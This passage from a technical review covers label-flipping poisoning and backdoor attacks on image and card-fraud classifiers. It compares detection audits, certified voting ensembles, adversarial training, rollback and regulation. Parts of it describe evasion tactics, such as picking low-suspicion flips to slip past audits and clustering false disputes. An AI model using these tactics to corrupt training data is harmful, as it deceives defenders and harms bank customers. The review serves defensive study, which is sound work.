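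SPECTRE performs much worse when the defender doesn't know which class contains the false labels. When Dey and Islam ranked all dog–cat images together by SPECTRE score and deleted the top 2,728, they caught only 23% of the false labels. Deleting the same number from the affected class alone would have caught 81%. If the defender knew the class, SPECTRE would be roughly competitive with the class-average audit on this pair.

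A bank that copied SPECTRE's rule would lose many correct fraud labels. In the earlier audit example, about 3,000 of the bank's 20,000 fraud labels were false. Deleting 20% of each class would remove 4,000 fraud labels, at least 1,000 of them correct, even if the test ranked every false label as more suspicious than the correct ones.

### A better detection score can leave a worse model

Dey and Islam also compared tests that each deleted 2,728 images on the dog–cat pair, all using DINOv2 features.

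| Test | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 0.967 | 0.35 | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.35 | 67.3% |
| Trimmed class-average | 0.951 | 0.73 | 25.7% |

The class-average test had the lowest AUROC, but deletion based on its ranking produced by far the safest model. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while deletion removes only the top of it. With 48,500 correct labels, an AUROC of 0.95 means that a false label has about 2,400 correct ones above it on average. Two tests can have the same average even if one puts most false labels at the top and the other spreads them through the ranking.

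This problem would be worse at a bank. If 1,000 of its ten million labels were false, a test with an AUROC of 0.99 would still rank about 100,000 correct labels as more suspicious than the average false one.

AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking and predicted the large differences here better. Dey and Islam point out that it can also mislead, because trimming the class averages raised AUPRC from 0.67 to 0.73 while attack success rose from 23.0% to 25.7%. This is weak evidence, because the rise in attack success is about the size of the normal variation between training runs. That variation is much too small to explain the gap between 25.7% and 67.3%.

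### Where the best audit falls short

The class-average audit removed the backdoor completely on only one of four pairs. On dog–cat, cat–dog and car–truck, attack success stayed at about 24%. Some of this is ordinary confusion, since a model trained on correct labels also classifies 6% of dogs carrying the trigger as cats.

Dey and Islam tried to explain the difference by counting how many images in the first class of a pair could be given the second class's label and still share a label with at least half their neighbours. The count was zero for only one pair, truck–deer, and ranged from 72 to 265 for the other three. Among those three, it did not predict how much of the attack would survive. A defender could not rely on the count anyway, because calculating it requires correct labels.

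An attacker who knows how the audit works can evade it by flipping only labels that would get low suspicion scores. Against such an attacker on the dog–cat pair, the class-average test found 1.4% of the flips and the neighbour test found 58.5%. Under the same limit on detection, the attacker could hide 579 flips from the class-average test but only 5 from the neighbour test.

Avoiding detection also weakened the attack. Deleting 5% of the data lowered the success rate of these stealthier attacks by four or five percentage points, to between 14% and 24%, so their success rate without any defence must have been below 30%, compared with 94.7% for the original attack. The audit therefore has some value as a deterrent, even when it finds few of the flipped labels.

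Beyond some point, catching more flipped labels did not clearly reduce attack success. When the attacker avoided the class-average test, one audit caught 45% of the flips and another caught 28%, but attack success differed by only two points, which is within the variation between runs. The remaining flips may be enough to keep what is left of the backdoor working.

All these results come from one type of model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with one working trigger and attacks that flipped at most 3% of labels. Each result is based on at most three training runs. Dey and Islam tested only deletion, and correcting the suspicious labels might work better.

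### Finding features for payments

DINOv2 can identify the class of 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images from their nearest neighbours, without any training on that dataset. A bank would struggle to find an equivalent model for transactions, because a purchase with a stolen card can have the same amount, shop and hour as a legitimate one, whereas photographs of dogs resemble each other.

The bank could use the raw features, which no label has influenced, but the results would then depend on how it scales them. If the eight-payment example treated €100 as equal to 1 km, distance from home would determine almost every neighbour. It could also take features from a model trained before the suspected attack, although those features would reflect any older false labels. Neither approach appears to have been tested against a label-only backdoor in payment data.

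### Tests on tabular data and real errors

In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) tested search methods on seven tabular datasets, including one of card fraud. They randomly flipped 20% of the labels, let each method select the same number of cases, and assumed that a reviewer would correct every false label among them. In the fraud data, which had 1,107 training payments, the best methods missed 11.5% of the false labels (about 25), compared with about 36% (about 80) for standard confident learning.

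Much of this gap came from the out-of-fold predictions. A simple score based on the model's final predictions missed 13.6% of the false labels when the model had trained on the payment being checked, but 35.9% when it had not. Each out-of-fold model has fewer payments to learn from, which may matter in such a small dataset.

The best methods averaged the model's predictions over the whole of training. They work because a model usually learns common patterns before it memorises random errors. But an attacker can choose false labels that the poisoned model fits easily, as in FALFA, the attack on tabular data described earlier. These methods would probably find fewer of those labels.

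The fraud data were also unusually balanced. Pickler and colleagues kept one fraud for every two legitimate payments. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, 1,107 payments would contain only about two frauds. Their result helps compare methods, but it does not show how many false labels a bank would find.

*Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (Ali, Kang and Seneviratne, 2026) compared eight detectors on tabular and medical data and found that none was consistently best. Tests that looked only for unusual features were largely uninformative, because a false label does not change a payment's features. Detection also tended to be worse when many features were strongly correlated, as they might be in fraud data that includes several versions of a customer's average spending.

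To imitate mistakes on ambiguous cases, Ali and colleagues flipped the labels to which a simple model assigned the lowest probabilities. In two-class data, this can make a label look more plausible, because flipping a label with a 10% probability produces one with a 90% probability. Some of the artificial errors may therefore have been harder to detect than real ones.

Confident learning has had mixed results on real label errors. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), human reviewers found that 11.8% of 40,000 scanned documents had wrong or doubtful labels. Confident learning gave estimates of 2% to 6%, and with its default settings it found less than a quarter of the bad labels. It did better on small photographs in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), where its estimates were 70% to 101% of the true error rate. These estimates vary too much to replace a random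 audit.

### Cleaning test data with the model under test

A bank might also use its fraud model to correct the labels in its test data. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Tittelfitz, 2023) shows that this can make the model look better than it is. Tittelfitz worked on fraud prevention at Amazon Web Services, where the main concern was fraud recorded as legitimate.

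Suppose 1,000 test cases are labeled "legitimate", but an audit suggests that 20 are frauds. The model flags 30 cases, 14 of them frauds and 16 honest. Its actual false alarm rate is 16 out of 980, or 1.6%, but the rate measured from the recorded labels is 30 out of 1,000, or 3.0%. The bank then relabels the 20 highest-scoring cases as fraud. Only 10 flagged cases are still labeled "legitimate", so the measured rate falls to 10 out of 980, or 1.0%.

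The bank relabelled the right number of cases, but some were honest customers whom the model had wrongly scored as risky. Relabelling them as frauds counted the model's mistakes as successes. Tittelfitz proves that, if all recorded frauds are real and the bank relabels the right number of cases, using the model's own scores to choose them never overstates the false alarm rate. This method also gives the lowest estimate of that rate of any cleaning method that makes the same number of errors. He proposes training many weaker models on separate periods and letting them vote on which labels to change, so that the errors depend less on the model under test.

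### Frauds that are not outliers

Paladini and colleagues, the Milan group who simulated thefts from bank accounts, argue that outlier detection and label sanitisation are unsuited to defending against their attack. The thief chooses payments that resemble the victim's normal spending, so the thefts do not stand out from legitimate payments. In their tests, an existing defence based on anomaly detection brought no significant improvement.

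If a thief makes an €850 transfer that looks like the victim's usual rent, and all 20 of its nearest neighbours are legitimate, the transfer's default label of "legitimate" gets a suspicion score of zero in the neighbour test. If the victim later reports the theft, the label changes to "fraud" and the score rises to 100%, so the test would flag the correct label for deletion.

The argument applies to thefts recorded as legitimate. A false dispute of an ordinary purchase instead puts a "fraud" label among legitimate payments, where the neighbour test can find it. But the test cannot distinguish that dispute from a genuine report of a well-disguised theft. To tell them apart, the bank needs other evidence, such as which device made the payment.

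False labels can also be hard to find when similar cases share the same error. If a ring disputes many similar purchases in one segment, each disputed purchase will have others among its neighbours, and their labels will agree. Confident learning has a similar weakness. Every fold contains some of the ring's disputes, so each model learns that the segment is risky and its predictions support the false labels. Likewise, if a whole group of connected, undetected frauds is labelled "legitimate", comparing its members with one another will not reveal the error.

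Tittelfitz describes another possible attack, in which fraudsters create accounts that look fraudulent and then abandon them. The accounts never do anything that would justify action, so they keep the label "legitimate" and the model learns that similar accounts are safe. A neighbour test could find these accounts if they resemble known frauds, but not if the fraudsters create enough of them to outnumber the frauds nearby.

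### Deleting rare frauds

Even a high-risk group of payments usually contains more legitimate payments than frauds, so deleting payments with suspicious labels can remove most of the evidence that the group is risky. Suppose 30% of 1,000 similar payments are frauds, and every label is correct. The bank finds each payment's 20 nearest neighbours within the group and deletes the payment if more than half have a different label. If the frauds are randomly mixed among the others, the bank will delete about 95% of the frauds but less than 2% of the legitimate payments. The recorded fraud rate will fall from 30% to about 2%, and a model trained on the remaining payments will greatly underestimate the group's risk.

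Astronomers face a similar problem when they search telescope images for rare events among many false detections. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that discarding the examples a model fits worst may remove rare but informative events. It sets a separate discard rate for each class. A bank could set separate rates for fraud and legitimate labels, though it would still tend to discard the most unusual frauds.

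Some methods also delete far too many examples. In *AQuA* (2023), a benchmark of label-cleaning methods that includes card fraud data, confident learning removed 57% of training examples on average, while the other methods removed less than 14%. It also changed the balance between classes more than the others. Sending suspicious fraud labels to reviewers is therefore safer than deleting them automatically.

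### What each test can find

Experiments support the entries on random flips and FLIP in this table. The other entries are inferences from how the tests work.

| Manipulation | Neighbour test | Class-average test | Confident learning | Spectral test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips of clear cases | Usually visible | Usually visible | Usually visible, though it can miss many | Visible if they stand out within a class |
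| False disputes of scattered ordinary purchases | Visible, but disguised thefts look the same | Visible, but disguised thefts look the same | Visible, but disguised thefts look the same | May stand out among frauds |
| Many false disputes in one segment | Hidden if they are one another's neighbours | Visible if the purchases resemble an average legitimate payment | Hidden if the model learns that the segment is risky | May look like a new type of fraud |
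| Unreported theft that resembles known fraud | Visible unless similar thefts are also unreported | Visible if close to the fraud average | Visible if the model gives it a high fraud probability | May stand out among legitimate payments |
| Unreported theft that imitates the victim's spending | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| FLIP backdoor in photographs | Nearly hidden in poisoned features, much more visible in label-free ones | With label-free features, removed on one pair and about a quarter left on three | With label-free features, more than half left on truck–deer and dog–cat | SPECTRE nearly removed it on truck–deer but left about half on dog–cat, deleting 20% of each class |

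## Limiting the damage in training and recovering afterwards

Audits and searches will miss some false labels, so a bank also needs training methods that tolerate them and a plan for undoing any harm they still cause. Some of these methods have a mathematical guarantee, while others are supported only by experiments.

### Partition and vote

A bank can limit a false label's influence by letting it affect only one of many models. For example, the bank could divide its training data into 101 parts, train a separate model on each, and classify each new payment by a vote of the models. The division must not depend on the labels, or an attacker could use false labels to move payments between parts.

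If 70 models classify a payment as legitimate and 31 classify it as fraud, the margin is 39 votes. In the worst case, one flipped label changes the vote of the model trained on it, which reduces the margin by two. After 19 flips in 19 different parts of the training data, the vote would still be 51 to 50 for legitimate, but a twentieth could make it 50 to 51. The guarantee that no 19 flips can change the answer is called a certificate. It guarantees only that the answer is stable, and the answer may still be wrong.

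The worst case, in which a single flip changes a model's vote, is often too pessimistic because many models would need several. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many flips each model needs and then find the smallest total that would change the result. Suppose 10 of the 70 models need 2 flips each and the other 60 need 6. An attacker has to change 20 votes, which takes at least 10 × 2 + 10 × 6 = 80 flips, so the certificate rises from 19 flips to 79.

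Calculating how many label flips a single neural network can withstand is normally very slow. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a theoretical result that an infinitely wide network behaves like a simpler model based on similarities between examples. With a setting that stops the model from fitting individual examples closely, its prediction becomes a vote among the training labels, weighted by similarity. Suppose four labels contribute 3, 3, 2 and 2 points towards "legitimate", and two contribute 1 point each towards "fraud". "Legitimate" leads by 8 points. Flipping one 3-point label cuts the lead to 2, and flipping the other 3-point label reverses it. The attacker does best by flipping the most influential labels first, so the exact certificate is one flip, meaning the prediction can withstand any one flip but not every pair.

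On CIFAR-10, the small-photograph collection used to test FLIP, this method certified a median of 219 flips with 10 parts, meaning that half of the correctly classified test images could withstand at least that many. With 1,000 parts the median was 173. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report this difference as a gain of up to 26.5% over the older worst-case method, with 100 times fewer parts. On handwritten digits, the median was 356 flips with 12 parts, compared with 82 with 1,200 parts.

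Splitting the data into more parts helped when the individual models were less robust. But in several comparisons, a single model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than any ensemble, so splitting the data can reduce robustness. The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For real networks, they are approximations that improve with width. They do not apply to the boosted trees that many banks use.

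### Attacks that change purchases as well as labels

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) certifies predictions against attackers who change features and labels together, as a fraud ring that disputes its own purchases can. The framework also covers changes these attackers make to the case the model has to classify.

The defender draws many random samples of the data, adds random noise to the features and labels, trains a model on each sample, and averages the models' answers. An attack changes the probability of each possible noisy training set. Rose and Oprea calculate an upper limit on that change and check whether the leading answer would stay the same. Their certificates specify both how many examples are altered and how heavily, because a prediction may withstand many slight alterations but only a few heavy ones.

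The sampling step alone explains why such guarantees cover small attacks. Suppose each model trains on 1,000 payments drawn at random from 100,000.

| Corrupted payments | Models that see none of them |
|---|---|
| 20 | 82% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

With 20 corrupted payments, at most 18% of the votes can change, so an answer with 70% support keeps its majority. This argument no longer provides a guarantee when 1,000 payments are corrupted, because nearly every model is trained on at least one of them.

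Rose and Oprea assume an attacker who can replace training examples but cannot insert or delete them. This assumption doesn't fit payment fraud well, because a fraud ring adds purchases that would not otherwise exist.

### A few flips beside thousands of disputes

In the earlier audit example, about 3,000 of a bank's 20,000 fraud labels were false. A certificate for 19 flips can show that 19 further flips would leave a prediction unchanged, but not what the model would have predicted if those 3,000 labels had been correct. The ring that made a safe segment look dangerous used 101 false disputes, more than the certificate covers.

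Splitting the data also does more harm when fraud is rare. If 100,000 payments include 200 frauds and are split among 101 models, each model gets about two frauds on average, and about 14 get none. With ten million payments and 20,000 fraud labels, each model would get about 200, which is more workable.

A bank could make the guarantee more useful by dividing the data by customer. If all of a customer's payments go to the same part, and the models share nothing else learned from the data, the 39-vote margin in the example covers 19 dishonest customers, however many purchases each one makes and disputes. The bank could also put accounts that share a device in the same part. A ring with 101 accounts that the bank cannot link would still exceed the 19-customer limit.

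### Adversarial training

Another approach is to attack the model during training, so that it learns not to depend heavily on a few labels. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) does this with FLORAL, which the paper describes as a game in which the trainer moves first and a simulated attacker responds.

FLORAL trains a support vector machine, which weights each training example by its influence on the boundary between the classes. In the experiments, the simulated attacker flips the labels of a random half of the examples with the largest weights. The model takes one training step on the altered labels, which changes the weights, and the attacker chooses again. Flipping the labels that raise the model's loss the most would be simpler, but Bal and colleagues argue that those examples lie far from the boundary, where this type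 of model is already robust to false labels.

FLORAL was tested on film reviews and on synthetic two-dimensional points. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test data after training on flipped labels.

| Data | Labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | None | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Film reviews | 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
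| Film reviews | 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 77.2% |
| Synthetic points | None | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic points | 20% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 78.7% |

For the reviews, the neural network was the language model RoBERTa, and the support vector machines used features taken from it. With 40% of labels flipped, FLORAL beat RoBERTa by 9.2 percentage points, and the ordinary support vector machine beat RoBERTa by 8.7. Adversarial training therefore added only about half a point on the reviews, though it added much more on the synthetic data.

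Neither dataset resembles card fraud. If a bank with 100,000 payments, 200 of them fraudulent, let the simulated attacker flip 1% of labels in each round, the attacker would have 1,000 flips, enough to relabel every fraud and have 800 left. The bank would have to set separate limits on flipping fraud labels and legitimate labels. Bal and colleagues also note that the defence may work less well against attacks unlike the one it trains on.

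### Training a shared model among banks

In federated learning, banks can train a shared model without pooling their customers' data. Each bank trains on its own payments and sends only a model update to a central server. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence in which every participant also reports how accurate the shared model is on its own labels. The server reduces the influence of participants with below-average accuracy and eventually excludes those whose trust score is repeatedly very low. With 40% of participants flipping labels, average accuracy on handwritten digits was 97.1% with this defence, compared with 51.9% for ordinary averaging of the updates.

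This defence assumes that a dishonest participant can falsify its labels but cannot alter the training code, the model update or the accuracy report. A bank that controls its own computers could alter any of these unless special hardware or another check prevents it. Rahman and colleagues also acknowledge that the server may exclude an honest participant whose data differ from everyone else's.

Hiding fraud would also barely change a bank's reported accuracy. If 0.2% of a bank's payments were fraudulent and it relabelled them all as legitimate, its reported accuracy would change by at most 0.2 percentage points. Under the published settings, a shortfall of that size would reduce the bank's trust by 0.0000004 per round, while each of the 20 participants starts with 0.05.

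### Artificial frauds that look like customers

Paladini and colleagues, the Milan group that simulated thefts from bank accounts, also designed a defence for fraud detectors. It adds artificial thefts, labelled correctly as fraud, to the training data so that the detector can learn to recognise careful thefts before real ones occur.

The bank starts with a random legitimate transfer. It keeps the amount and time, which a thief can copy from the victim's habits, and changes details that are harder to copy, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. In one example, the recipient of a €3,100 transfer changes from an Italian account to a Spanish one. The bank then runs the altered transfer through its current detector. If the detector classifies it as legitimate, the bank replaces the original in the training data with the altered transfer, labelled as fraud, and retrains the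 detector.

The defence reduced the average amount stolen across three attack strategies for every type of detector, with retraining every two weeks.

| Detector | Attacker knows some victims' past transfers | Also knows the features and retraining schedule | Knows everything, including the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −99% | −100% | −76% |
| Random forest | −93% | −83% | −70% |
| Support vector machine | −91% | −86% | −73% |
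| Logistic regression | −75% | −72% | −56% |
| Neural network | −57% | −65% | −35% |
| Active learning | −6% | −56% | −24% |

The active-learning detector combined the same random forest with an autoencoder, a network that learns normal behaviour without labels. In one test, the amount stolen rose by 31.9%, from €46,622 to €61,491. The paper's introduction gives 31.89% as a reduction, but the results list it as an increase. With weekly retraining, the largest rise was 38.7%. The autoencoder may partly explain these results, since labels do not directly affect its training, but Paladini and colleagues did not test this.

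False positives rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate transfers before the change would flag between 5.7% and 9.1% afterwards, which is about 700 to 4,100 extra false alarms per 100,000 legitimate transfers. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the cost of each false alarm.

Most of the benefit came from catching the first thefts, which let the bank protect the account before more false labels entered the training data. The defence was less effective after a thief had got through. In some tests, the amount stolen then grew faster from week to week than without the defence, although the total was lower.

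The same group designed the attack and the defence, so the two share assumptions. The artificial frauds copy amounts and times but change recipients, as the simulated thief does. A thief who hijacked a customer's own connection would leave fewer differences to learn from. The bank also needs to start with training data free of such thefts. Because the defence deals with frauds recorded as legitimate, it offers no obvious protection against false disputes.

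### Holding back new labels

A bank needs a recovery plan whichever training method it uses. It can start by keeping new labels out of the training data while it checks their sources for unusual bursts. Two weeks would be enough to notice a sudden rise in disputes from linked accounts, and about a month would also give many merchants time to send evidence.

The quarantine should affect only training. The bank still has to refund victims and block stolen cards immediately. It must also leave the disputed payments out of the training set. If it holds back 100 fraud reports but keeps the payments in the set under their default label, the quarantine can cause up to 100 fraudulent payments to be labeled as legitimate.

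Waiting also slows the model's response to new schemes, and an attacker might file false disputes to make the bank hold back genuine reports from the same segment. The bank can reduce both problems by releasing labels quickly when independent evidence, such as a report from its own investigators, confirms them.

### Comparing the new model with the old one

Before a retrained model goes live, the bank should compare it with the current model on cases whose labels come from random audits. Staff who train models should not have access to these cases, and no model should train on them. The bank should also set the two models' thresholds so that both flag the same share of legitimate payments. Otherwise, a difference in thresholds could look like a difference in quality.

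Suppose the set contains 1,000 frauds, 100 of them from the segment that a ring wants to exploit. In that segment, the old model catches 80 and the new one 65. The old model catches 17 frauds that the new one misses, and the new one catches two that the old one misses. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons. With no change in other segments, overall recall falls only from 80% to 78.5%, which the bank might have accepted as normal variation. A bank that compares 50 segments should still expect a few false alarms and should collect more cases before drawing conclusions.

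The current model may itself have learned from false labels. If the bank accepts a one-point drop in recall at each monthly release, an attacker could reduce recall by 12 percentage points in a year without any release failing the check. Also comparing each new model with the version from a year earlier would reveal the decline, although some of it could come from thieves changing their methods.

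Backdoors are harder to catch this way. If one payment in 100,000 carries the trigger, a random set of 3,400 payments has a 97% chance of containing none. The bank can also run the new model on live payments without acting on its scores, then investigate the payments that it scores most differently from the current model. This trial gives the bank far more payments to compare, but it helps only if someone uses the trigger while it is running.

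### Tracing the labels and rolling back

When a release check fails, or a live model starts missing fraud, the bank needs to find the labels responsible. The event history described earlier lets it group recent labels by cardholder, device, merchant, investigator and reason code. It can then retrain the model several times, leaving out a different suspicious group each time. If leaving out 101 disputes from linked accounts restores recall in the damaged segment, those disputes are the likely cause. This works only if the bank has kept the exact data used to train each version.

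If the damaged model is already in use, the bank should roll back to a version trained before the first suspicious label arrived, which may be older than the previous version. The bank also has to restore that version's decision threshold and feature calculations, because the old model's scores may lead to different decisions under the new threshold.

An older model will not detect recent fraud schemes, so investigators may need to write temporary rules for them. Rolling back also leaves customers' histories unchanged, so a theft recorded as a normal transfer can still make the next one look normal. The bank must remove known thefts from these histories, as the Milan detectors did when calculating a customer's normal spending.

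The bank can then correct the labels it has investigated, leave out those it cannot settle, and retrain. The new model should pass the same release check as any other.

### Decisions made in the meantime

Replacing the model does not reverse the decisions it made. The bank should use the corrected model to rescore every payment and alert from the affected period, and investigate those where the decision would have been different. It may find customers whose cards it blocked for no good reason, alerts it removed from the queue, and thefts nobody has reported.

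These decisions also affect the next training set. Suppose the damaged model approved 40 payments that the corrected model would stop, and declined 300 that the corrected model would approve. The 40 may already be labeled legitimate by default, although some are probably fraudulent. The 300 have no outcome, so the next training set will contain too few legitimate payments of that kind. If the bank retrains before dealing with both groups, some of the damage will return even though the bank has removed every label from the original attack.

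### What deleting data can and cannot do

The surest way to remove a label's direct influence is to retrain the model without it. Whether that is enough depends on the kind of error. In the earlier example of two segments, false disputes raised segment B's recorded fraud rate from 1% to 2%. Deleting the 101 falsely disputed payments brings the rate back to 1%. But segment A had 140 frauds recorded as legitimate. Deleting them raises its recorded rate only from 0.60% to 0.61%, while the true rate is 2%, so the bank has to relabel them as fraud.

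Dividing the data reduces the computation needed for exact deletion, because the bank retrains only the models that used the deleted labels. If one customer filed all 101 false disputes and the bank divided its data by customer, it would retrain one model. If the disputes were scattered at random among 101 parts, it would retrain about 64.

Approximate unlearning is meant to avoid retraining by adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several such methods on image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025). The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. The study did not cover fraud models, but many of those are small enough to retrain in full, so there is little reason to rely on a less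 certain method.

Deletion also depends on finding the right labels, and even after the best audit of FLIP, full retraining usually left part of the backdoor in place. Deleting a label from one model does not remove its effect on other models that learned from that model's decisions.

### What official texts require

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks describes cleaning training data, using robust training methods such as voting among models, and checking where data came from and whether anyone has altered them. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance, so it does not oblige a bank to do any of these.

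The EU AI Act's duties apply mainly to systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires their developers to manage how they collect, label and clean data, and to make the data as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires suitable measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. It also covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning after release takes in its own biased outputs.

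Most card-fraud models fall outside these duties. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. A single score used for both credit assessment and fraud detection might not qualify for the exception.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment in force since July has postponed the high-risk duties. For listed uses such as credit scoring, they now apply from 2 December 2027.
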